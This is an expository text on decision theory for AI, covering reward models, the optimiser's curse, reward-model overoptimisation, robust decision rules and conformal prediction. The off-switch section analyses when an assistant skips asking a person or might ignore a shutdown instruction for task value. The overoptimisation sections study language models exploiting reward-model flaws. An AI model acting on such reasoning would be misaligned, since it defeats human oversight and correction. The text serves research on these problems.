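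He and his colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties would not dominate training. On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a small model's abstentions from about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model with accurate confidence estimates that followed the rule would have reached at least 90%, so this one was overconfident or did not follow the rule consistently.

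A model could also answer every question and use its wording to show how likely each answer is to be right, leaving users to apply their own error costs. So far the wording is a poor guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were right 36.0% of the time and unhedged ones 59.8%. With nothing else to go on, a user who needs an answer to be at least 50% likely to be right should accept the unhedged answers and reject the hedged ones. The hedges don't help a user who needs 75%, who should reject both kinds, or one who needs only 25%, who should accept both.

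## Utilities learned from human choices, and the effect of maximising them

Nobody can write down a loss for every mistake a language model might make, so developers try to infer what people want from people's choices. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many of these answers to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score takes the place of utility in the expected utility rule.

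### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the formula gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. The probability that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

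Here $r_i=\ln p_i$ is the item's score. If two responses have the same score, people should choose each half the time. They should choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 95% if they differ by 3.

Training minimises the log loss on the choices people made. If 73 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when A scores about 1 more than B. Because the reward model is a neural network, it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

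Only differences between scores affect the predicted choices, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change them. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device.

### What the scale measures

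Choices between gambles determine how far apart two von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are. The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores instead depends on how consistently people choose one response over the other, which can be very different from how much better that response is.

Suppose 99% of people prefer a response without spelling mistakes to the same response with them. The difference in score is $\ln(99/1)$, or about 4.6. In another pair, one response recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but the error is hard to spot, so only 60% of people choose the safe response. That difference is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.4. A language model trained to maximise its average score would lose less by recommending dangerous doses in ten responses than by making spelling mistakes in one.

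The scores would measure utility if people chose by utility plus a random error with the same distribution in every comparison. The distribution is not the same in the spelling and dosage examples, because some differences are much easier to see than others. The distribution must also have a particular shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula follows from a more general model only under specific assumptions about the distribution of scores. Under Bradley–Terry, a 99.9% choice rate implies a utility gap 6.9 times as large as a 73% rate does, but if the errors are normally distributed, the gap is only 5.0 times as large.

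If people made no errors, their choices would reveal only how they rank the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a utility function can then be learned only up to an order-preserving transformation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would fit the choices, and so would 1, 2 and 100. The Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the gaps between scores grew, so the final gaps would depend on when the developer stopped training.

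A ranking is enough to pick the best of several responses, but training a language model for the highest average score also requires the sizes of the gaps between scores. The average depends on those gaps, just as the walker's umbrella decision changed with the utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't by itself justify this averaging, because it starts from preferences between gambles and nobody asked the labellers about gambles. The results on the reward hypothesis also start from such preferences.

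### Inconsistent choices and disagreement

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of successive choices multiply. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, perhaps because A and C are hard to compare, no set of scores fits all three rates. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting reward model scores A above B and B above C by about 0.46 each, so it predicts rates of 61%, 61% and 72%, which are wrong for every pair.

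Disagreement between people can cause a worse problem, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Take three equally large groups with these rankings:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. No utility function can agree with all three majorities, because that would require $u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$.

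If the training data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair has a two-to-one majority. If the data contain no comparisons of A with C, the best fit puts A above B by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and B above C by the same amount. The developer's choice of which pairs to show can therefore give A the highest score, even though two thirds of people prefer C to A.

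A 73% choice rate could also mean that everyone chooses A 73% of the time, or that 73% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. The score difference is 1 in both cases. In the second case, it measures the size of the majority but not how much either side cares. Maximising the score would give everyone the majority's preferred response, even when a system could give different people different responses.

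### Options that people cannot compare

Someone may also have no preference to report, like Jane, the electrician who couldn't compare two careers. She would still have to pick one in a labelling task that offers only two buttons. Benavoli and colleagues model what a learning system would infer from such forced choices.

In their model, a person judges responses by two standards, say helpfulness and privacy, and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. When forced to choose, the person gives helpfulness a weight of $w$ and privacy a weight of $1-w$, and $w$ varies from one occasion to the next. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be a response's advantages over its rival on the two standards. If $w$ has an average of $t$ and a small standard deviation $\tau$, the probability of choosing the response is approximately

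$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1+(1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Let $t$ be 0.5 and $\tau$ be 0.1. A response that is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 0.8 on privacy has an average advantage of 0.1, and the person chooses it about 71% of the time. A response that is better by 0.1 on both standards has the same average advantage, but the person chooses it every time.

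When a single utility is fitted to the choices alone, the person in the first case seems to make mistakes by sometimes choosing the worse option. In the model, the choices vary because the person hasn't settled a trade-off, and none of them is a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for random weights that follow a beta distribution, and cite work on other mechanisms with the same effect. They didn't test how often labellers behave this way.

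Their remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to learn several utilities instead of one. The answer "I can't compare these" is itself ambiguous, because someone who can't see a difference between the options may also give it. Offering a small improvement to one option, like Jane's $100 bonus for singing, would help distinguish the two cases.

### An assistant that is unsure what a person wants

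Whether people seem to make mistakes matters for supervision. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant whose only aim is to maximise a person's utility, which it has to learn from the person's choices. The assistant can carry out a proposal, drop it, or ask the person, who may accept or refuse. The model builds on the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which refusing means switching the assistant off.

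Suppose the proposal would either raise the person's utility by 2 or lower it by 2, and the assistant thinks it is 60% likely to be good. Carrying it out has an expected utility of 0.4, and dropping it has 0. Asking the person first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if they always judge correctly. If they judge wrongly 10% of the time, asking still has an expected utility of 1.0.

If the assistant is certain that the proposal is good, carrying it out is worth 2. Asking is worth only 1.8, because the person might refuse by mistake, so the assistant has no reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Asking is always at least as good as the alternatives if the person never errs, but if the person sometimes errs, it is never the best choice for an assistant that is certain of the person's utility.

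Uncertainty is therefore necessary for supervision in this model, but it isn't sufficient. If the assistant is 95% sure that the proposal is good and the person errs 10% of the time, carrying it out is worth 1.8 and asking is worth 1.7. In this example, asking is best only if the person's error rate is below the assistant's chance of being wrong.

The results assume that asking does not reduce utility, that the person reports preferences honestly, and that the assistant and the person both know how the utilities and errors are distributed. If asking does reduce utility, an assistant without uncertainty never asks, even when the person makes no errors. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantees can fail if the assistant and the person have different beliefs about the world.

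In the model, an assistant without uncertainty knows the person's utility exactly, so acting alone is good for the person. The danger comes from a system that learns a single best estimate of that utility and treats it as exact. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an assistant that used one best estimate never asked the person, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The simulated utilities came from the same family of functions the assistant assumed, so the test shows little about what happens when that assumption is wrong.

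Forced choices make the person seem unreliable, which makes supervision less likely. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if the assistant instead learns several utilities and the person makes no errors, no alternative to asking is better on every utility. This guarantee is weak because the assistant could still carry out a proposal that the person would refuse. Suppose the proposal scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for privacy, and the present situation scores 1 and 3. A person who accepts only improvements on both would refuse, but the assistant could act without asking because neither result is better on both.

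### Priorities that cannot be traded off

For an AI assistant, an instruction to shut down should perhaps take priority over any task. Benavoli and colleagues first try to express this with an ordinary utility function, which adds the value of the tasks to a bonus for following the instruction. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth up to 30. With three tasks left, the assistant could gain at most 90 by ignoring the instruction, so it shuts down. With four, it could gain 120, so it might continue.

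If the number of tasks has no limit, a larger bonus only postpones the problem. An infinite bonus would give every plan that follows the instruction the same infinite value, so the assistant couldn't choose between tasks. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a *lexicographic* utility, which compares plans first by whether they follow the instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties. Such utilities are "non-Archimedean", meaning no amount of the lower value can add up to the higher one, and they violate the continuity axiom.

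The argument assumes that the value of following the instruction doesn't depend on the task, and that the total value of the tasks is unlimited. If each later task counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, tasks worth up to 30 add up to at most 300, so a bonus of 301 is always enough. Savage's theorem requires bounded utility anyway, so the case for abandoning continuity is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

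The paper makes a better case for building the priority into the system than for learning it. If the preference data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, a reward model will learn to favour whichever result people chose more often, and apply that preference in both situations.

Strict priorities also lead to extreme caution when results are uncertain, as with the delivery robot that never leaves its depot. Benavoli and colleagues concede that a strict rule against killing might forbid driving a car, but they think an instruction to shut down is clear enough to avoid much of this problem. In their model, however, the assistant can follow the instruction with certainty. If testing its off switch again would make the switch even very slightly more reliable, a real assistant with strict priorities would have to run the test before starting any task.

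### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if the scores estimate the right quantity and are correct on average, decision makers who choose the option with the highest score get less from it, on average, than they expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose every option is really worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error from a standard normal distribution. Any one estimate is right on average, but the highest of several is likely to have a large positive error. With $n$ options, the average of the highest estimate is

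$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, derives this from the fact that the highest estimate is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are.

| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the highest estimate | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

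Someone who picks the best-looking of 100 worthless options therefore expects to gain 2.51 and gains nothing.

The overestimate doesn't depend on the errors being normally distributed or the options being equally good. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error is zero on average, so the chosen option's average error is at least zero. It is positive whenever there is some chance of choosing a worse option.

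The overestimate is smaller when the options differ more in value. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, it averages 0.54, and the decision maker finds the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Shared errors also reduce the overestimate. If a company's estimates for two ways of developing an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess raises or lowers both estimates, so it favours neither option.

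Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) stresses that the decision may be fine and that the error is in how much the decision maker expects from it. This is true when all the estimates are equally reliable, but otherwise the choice can be wrong as well. A comment on the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label of 50, and the other nine each contain 45 coins but have very unreliable labels between 36 and 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets only 45 coins.

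### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the option's value and combine it with a prior. If the true values have a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the estimate $V$ has a normal error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected true value is

$$m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m)$$

The correction moves every estimate towards the prior mean, and moves unreliable estimates further. If all the options are worth the same, $s^2$ is 0 and every corrected estimate equals the prior mean.

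Suppose there are 100 options, $m$ is 0, and both variances are 1. The highest estimate averages 3.55, but the option with that estimate is worth only 1.77 on average. The formula corrects this by halving the estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that, under the correct prior, choosing by corrected estimates removes the average disappointment and produces choices at least as good on average as choosing by the uncorrected ones.

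The expected utility rule is therefore not at fault, since it requires the expected value given everything the decision-maker knows, rather than the raw estimate. The curse is another result of as-if optimisation, this time with an estimated utility in place of an estimated probability.

The correction depends on the prior. If the decision maker in the last example thinks the true values have a variance of 4, the formula multiplies the highest estimate by 0.8. The decision maker then expects 2.84 and still gets 1.77. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior should come from. With many similar options, part of the prior can come from the estimates themselves. In this example, the estimates would have a variance of about 2, and subtracting the known error variance of 1 leaves about 1 for the true values. This doesn't work for a single unusual option, or when nobody knows how large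 the errors are.

Another remedy needs no prior. If each option has two independent estimates, one can choose with the first and predict the result with the second. The second estimate was not used to make the choice, so it is right on average. Machine-learning researchers use this method when they test a finished model on new data. But the choice then relies on only part of the evidence.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

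In some reinforcement learning algorithms, the overestimates build up. *Q-learning* estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. After an action, it adjusts that action's estimate towards the reward received plus the highest of its noisy estimates for actions in the next situation, discounted.

If ten actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 9/11, or 0.82, on average. The algorithm then uses this inflated estimate to update the value of the preceding situation, so the error spreads to earlier situations. In practice, some actions are overestimated more than others. If all were overestimated equally, the errors would do no harm.

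van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, tested this on Atari video games. They compared the values that a well-known algorithm, DQN, had estimated with the rewards it went on to collect. DQN consistently expected too much, in some games by a huge margin, and its scores in the most extreme cases fell when the overestimates began. Their alternative, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value. It made more accurate estimates and scored much higher on several games.

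The second network in Double DQN is an older copy of the first, so their errors aren't independent. For this reason, *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the method as only a partial remedy.

### When a higher score means a worse response

A reward model gives noisy estimates too, and training a language model on it amounts to searching through a vast number of responses for high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of this search. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its labels. They then optimised responses for the smaller models' scores and scored the results with the gold model.

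The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. They saw it with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gain in gold score was close to

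$$d(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, figures chosen for illustration, it is highest at about 148 responses, where it is 1.0, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

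The optimiser's curse can't explain the fall if the errors are independent and normal, because a higher estimate then always means a higher expected true value, though the expected true value rises by less than the estimate does. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or something other than noise is involved.

A simple example shows how a fall can happen. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses perfectly, and their values follow a standard normal distribution. One response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the model and scores 10, although its true value is −5.

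| Responses to choose from | Chance that one exploits the flaw | Average score of the winner | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | −1.97 |

The flaw hardly matters in a random sample, so the reward model would seem almost perfect if tested on ordinary responses. But a search for the highest score among many responses selects one that the flaw affects, and this can't be detected from the score alone.

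Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

The gold model also avoided the problems with human choices described above. It gave each response a single fixed score and always chose the higher-scoring one, so its choices were consistent. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require inconsistent or divided labellers. The experiments can't show how much worse such labellers make it.

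Later work found the same pattern in algorithms that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted results from these algorithms, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation is consistent across methods and model sizes.

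### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons should allow more optimisation before quality falls, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

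$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

The logarithm appears for the same reason that the values in the table of highest estimates grow slowly. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. If the values of these responses are independent and normal, the best is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, even if the data identify it perfectly. The advice for developers is to let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

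Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. For each reward model they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases the gain by only about 40%.

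The evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. For the same model, $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when Aouad and colleagues added random errors to the labels. For the larger reward models with error-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit significantly better.

The theory explains why gains level off but not why they fall. Its proof uses a reward model that gives the correct expected value of each response given the comparisons, which is the ideal form of the Bayesian correction. With such a model, allowing more optimisation can never reduce the expected true value. A fall therefore means that the reward model's scores aren't correct expected values, at least for the unusual responses that a wide search finds.

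One approach is to collect new comparisons after each round of optimisation, so that people can judge the responses that exploited flaws in the reward model and the next reward model can learn to score them low. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this over repeated rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable method, but it left less room for optimisation.

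## Decision rules for when no single probability can be trusted

The Bayesian correction for overestimated scores needs a prior, and sometimes the evidence only narrows the prior to a range. Suppose the alarm's operator knows only that the probability of a fault is between 0.05 and 0.28. With the usual losses of 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the threshold for sounding the alarm is 0.2, which falls inside that range, so the expected utility rule gives no answer.

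A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, all of them considered possible. The operator's set has one distribution for each fault probability in the range. If that probability is $p$, the expected loss is $1-p$ for sounding the alarm and $4p$ for staying silent. Over the range, the expected loss runs from 0.72 to 0.95 for sounding the alarm and from 0.20 to 1.12 for staying silent. Several rules turn these ranges into a decision, and they don't all lead to the same one.

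### Worst cases, regrets and midpoints

*Maxmin expected utility* means choosing the act whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest or, in terms of loss, the act with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary expected utility rule. If it contains every distribution, only each act's worst state counts, as in Wald's minimax rule.

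Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. They kept the independence axiom only for mixtures with an act whose result is certain, and added an axiom that allows people to like hedging. The rule also accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because the worst-case chance of winning is higher for red (1/3) than for black (0), and higher for "black or yellow" (2/3) than for "red or yellow" (1/3).

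*Minimax regret* starts by comparing each act with the better act at the same probability. At $p=0.05$, sounding the alarm has an expected loss of 0.95 and silence has 0.20, so sounding has a regret of 0.75. At $p=0.28$, silence has a regret of 1.12 − 0.72 = 0.40. Each is that act's largest regret in the range. A third approach uses the midpoint of the range, 0.165, as the probability and minimises expected loss.

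| Measure | Sound the alarm | Stay silent | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected loss | 0.95 | 1.12 | Sound |
| Largest regret | 0.75 | 0.40 | Stay silent |
| Expected loss at the midpoint | 0.835 | 0.66 | Stay silent |

The last two rows agree because, with only two acts, both rules depend on whether the midpoint of the range is below the threshold. If the range runs from $l$ to $u$ and includes the threshold, the largest regret is $1-5l$ for sounding and $5u-1$ for silence. Silence has the smaller one when the midpoint, $(l+u)/2$, is below the threshold of $0.2$. The two rules can differ when there are more than two acts.

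These figures assume that the operator can't randomise. If the operator sounded the alarm with probability 0.8, the expected loss would be 0.8 whatever $p$ is, which is a better worst case than either act alone. But few people would want a safety alarm to depend on chance.

The operator could also weigh the worst case against the best one, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed. If the worst case has weight $\alpha$, the weighted loss is $0.95\alpha+0.72(1-\alpha)$ for sounding and $1.12\alpha+0.20(1-\alpha)$ for silence. Sounding has the lower loss only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.75, so only a quite pessimistic operator would prefer it.

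Midpoints and equal probabilities depend on how one describes the possibilities, so they are not as neutral as they look. In Denœux's example of company shares, if the three economic scenarios are equally likely, the fourth share has the highest average, at 41 against 40.3 for the second. If the first scenario is split into two, one with life on Mars and one without, and the four resulting states are equally likely, the second share has the higher average, at 42.5 against 36.25 for the fourth.

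Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz showed that if duplicate states must not matter, and a few other conditions hold, only the best and worst results of each act can affect the choice. Denœux considers this a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. An awkward consequence is that an act that goes badly in one state out of a thousand ranks equally with an act that goes badly in all but one, if their best and worst results are the same. That makes sense only for someone so ignorant that the number of states means nothing to them, and the alarm's operator knows more than that.

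### Keeping loss and regret apart

Savage objected that an unavoidable loss can change the choice under Wald's minimax, and the same objection applies to maxmin expected utility. Suppose every safe machine needs a routine service that costs 1 unit, whether or not the alarm sounds, while a faulty one goes straight to repair. The service adds $1-p$ to the expected loss of both acts, so it doesn't change the regrets.

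It does change the worst cases. The highest expected loss is now 1.90 for sounding the alarm, at $p=0.05$, and 1.84 for silence, at $p=0.28$, so the maxmin choice switches to silence. Replacing losses with regrets also subtracts a constant within each state, so it can reverse a worst-case decision but never changes one based on a single probability.

Maximum regret depends on whom the operator is compared with. The losses in the original alarm table are already regrets, measured against someone who knows whether the machine is faulty. Their worst-case averages are 0.95 for sounding the alarm and 1.12 for not sounding it, so sounding it is better by this measure. The regrets of 0.75 and 0.40 are measured against someone who knows only the probability of a fault. Anyone who reports a maximum regret should therefore say which comparison they used.

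### Accepting more than one act

Some theorists think the evidence doesn't settle which act is best. Their rules discard the acts that the credal set rules out and keep the rest. An act is *E-admissible*, the philosopher Isaac Levi's term, if it is the best available act under at least one distribution in the set. It is *maximal*, in the statistician Peter Walley's sense, if no single alternative beats it under every distribution in the set. Sounding the alarm and staying silent are both E-admissible and maximal.

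The tests can give different results when there are three acts. Suppose the operator can also request an inspection, with a loss of 0.85 whatever the machine's state. Inspection beats sounding when $p$ is below 0.15 and beats silence when $p$ is above about 0.21, so it is maximal. But it is never the best of the three, because at every probability either sounding or silence has an expected loss of at most 0.8.

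Inspection also has the smallest worst-case expected loss, 0.85. As Jansen and Rodemann point out, an act chosen by its worst case may not be optimal under any distribution in the set. Whether this is a flaw depends partly on randomisation. Sounding the alarm with probability 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.8 in both states, so it dominates inspection. For an operator who can't or won't randomise, accepting an expected loss of 0.85 to avoid a possible 0.95 or 1.12 seems a reasonable hedge.

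A set of acceptable acts is useful when the decision maker can take several of them. Jansen and Rodemann give the example of self-training, in which a model labels new cases and then learns from some of them. It can add every acceptable case to its training data in one batch. But an alarm can't both sound and stay silent, so if both acts were acceptable, its operator would need a further rule to choose between them.

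### Distributionally robust optimisation

In machine learning, the maxmin rule appears as *distributionally robust optimisation*. The developer chooses a set $\mathcal U$ of data distributions and looks for the model with the lowest average loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\ell(f;Z)]$$

A common choice for $\mathcal U$ is every distribution whose KL divergence from the training data $\hat P$ is at most a radius $r$. Such a distribution can reweight the training cases but can't add new kinds of case. The search over infinitely many distributions then reduces to a search over one number:

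$$\sup_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma>0}\left\{\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big]+\frac r\gamma\right\}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss. The first term in the braces is the tilted risk, which economists call the entropic risk measure. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the link between it and the KL divergence. The worst distribution multiplies the weight of each case by a factor proportional to $e^{\gamma L}$, so cases with high losses count for more.

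Take the two models compared earlier, where A has a loss of 1 on every case and B has a loss of 0.5 on 95% of cases and 8 on the rest. Reweighting the cases leaves A's average loss at 1. With a radius of 0.01, reweighting can raise the share of B's bad cases from 5% to about 8.4%, which raises B's average loss from 0.875 to 1.13, so the robust choice is A. At radii below about 0.0027, the robust choice is B.

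A developer can set the radius by sampling error. If the set contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true average loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024) derives the smallest sufficient radius for sets built from a Bayesian posterior. The formula involves the true distribution, which nobody knows, so the developer has to approximate it from the data.

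For a single proportion, such as B's share of bad cases, a radius of about $1.92/n$ gives a set that contains the true value in roughly 95% of large samples of size $n$. With 100 records the radius is 0.019, and the developer should choose A. With 1,000 records it is 0.0019, and the developer should choose B. Caution about sampling error should decrease as data accumulate, and here it does.

A radius chosen this way gives little protection against distribution shift. If 10% of machines in the records are faulty, the radius must be 0.044 to cover a site where 20% are faulty, which is more than twenty times the radius for 1,000 records. The developer can't learn which other sites to allow for by collecting more data from the original factory.

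The same method can protect groups that do badly under the model with the best average, and Holland and Tanabe point out that it can do so even when the data don't record who belongs to which group. A group that makes up a share $s$ of the data has a KL divergence of exactly $\ln(1/s)$ from the whole. A set with that radius therefore contains every group of at least that size, identified or not, and the worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on each group's average loss.

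For groups of 5%, the radius is 3.0, far larger than 0.0019. A set this large also contains collections of cases that have nothing in common except a high loss. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, the worst distribution may consist entirely of mislabelled cases, and the developer would be training the model to reproduce mistakes. When developers know the groups, measuring each group's loss directly is a better safeguard.

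### Prediction sets

Another approach, *conformal prediction*, uses a model's scores to predict a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, even if the model's own probabilities are poor.

Suppose a model gives probabilities for several diagnoses, and its developer has kept 99 X-rays with known diagnoses out of training. For each X-ray, she calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. Say the 95th smallest score is 0.9. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.1. If the new patient is like the other 99, the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis.

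Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, asked what kind of decision maker should use such sets. Their answer is someone who cares about *value at risk*, the highest utility that an act reaches with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This person should choose the act with the best worst case inside the set $C(x)$:

$$a(x)=\arg\max_a\ \min_{y\in C(x)}u(a,y)$$

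In their medical example, the possible diagnoses include pneumonia and COVID-19. Suppose the set contains just these two. Giving antibiotics has a utility of 10 if the patient has pneumonia and 3 if the patient has COVID-19; in the same order, the utilities are 3 and 10 for quarantine, 7 and 8 for further testing, and 0 and 0 for doing nothing. The rule recommends testing, which guarantees a utility of at least 7 if the set contains the true diagnosis. Across all patients, the actual utility reaches the guaranteed level for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of them.

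The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explain why a decision maker who judges acts by their value at risk can use a well-chosen set of outcomes in place of the full probabilities and lose nothing. An act's value at risk equals its highest worst-case utility across all sets that contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays. When they calibrated a model and maximised expected utility, it recommended no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. Their method, with $\alpha=0.02$, reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. On film recommendations, with $\alpha=0.05$, it recommended 75% fewer disliked films, and average utility fell by 15%.

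The utility table explains much of the X-ray result, which makes the result a weaker case against expected utility than it first appears. Doing nothing has a utility of 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while testing has a utility of 4 for the healthy patient and 8 for the one with COVID-19. If these are the only two possibilities, doing nothing has the higher expected utility until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%, and a doctor who finds that threshold alarming should change the utilities in the table.

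Value at risk also ignores how bad the remaining outcomes are. If 4% of machines are faulty and $\alpha$ is 0.05, silence has a value at risk of 0, whether a miss has a loss of 4 or 4,000. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, returned to expected loss for this reason. They treat a prediction set $S$ as a credal set that contains every distribution giving $S$ a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The worst-case expected loss of act $a$ is

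$$\ell_{\text{in}}(a)+\alpha\,\max\{0,\ \ell_{\text{out}}(a)-\ell_{\text{in}}(a)\}$$

where $\ell_{\text{in}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ are the act's largest losses inside and outside the set. Suppose the alarm's prediction set contains only "safe", with $\alpha=0.05$. Sounding the alarm scores 1 and silence scores 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the operator should stay silent. If a miss has a loss of 100, silence scores 5 and the alarm should sound. Under Kiyani and colleagues' rule the operator would stay silent in both cases, because "faulty" isn't in the set.

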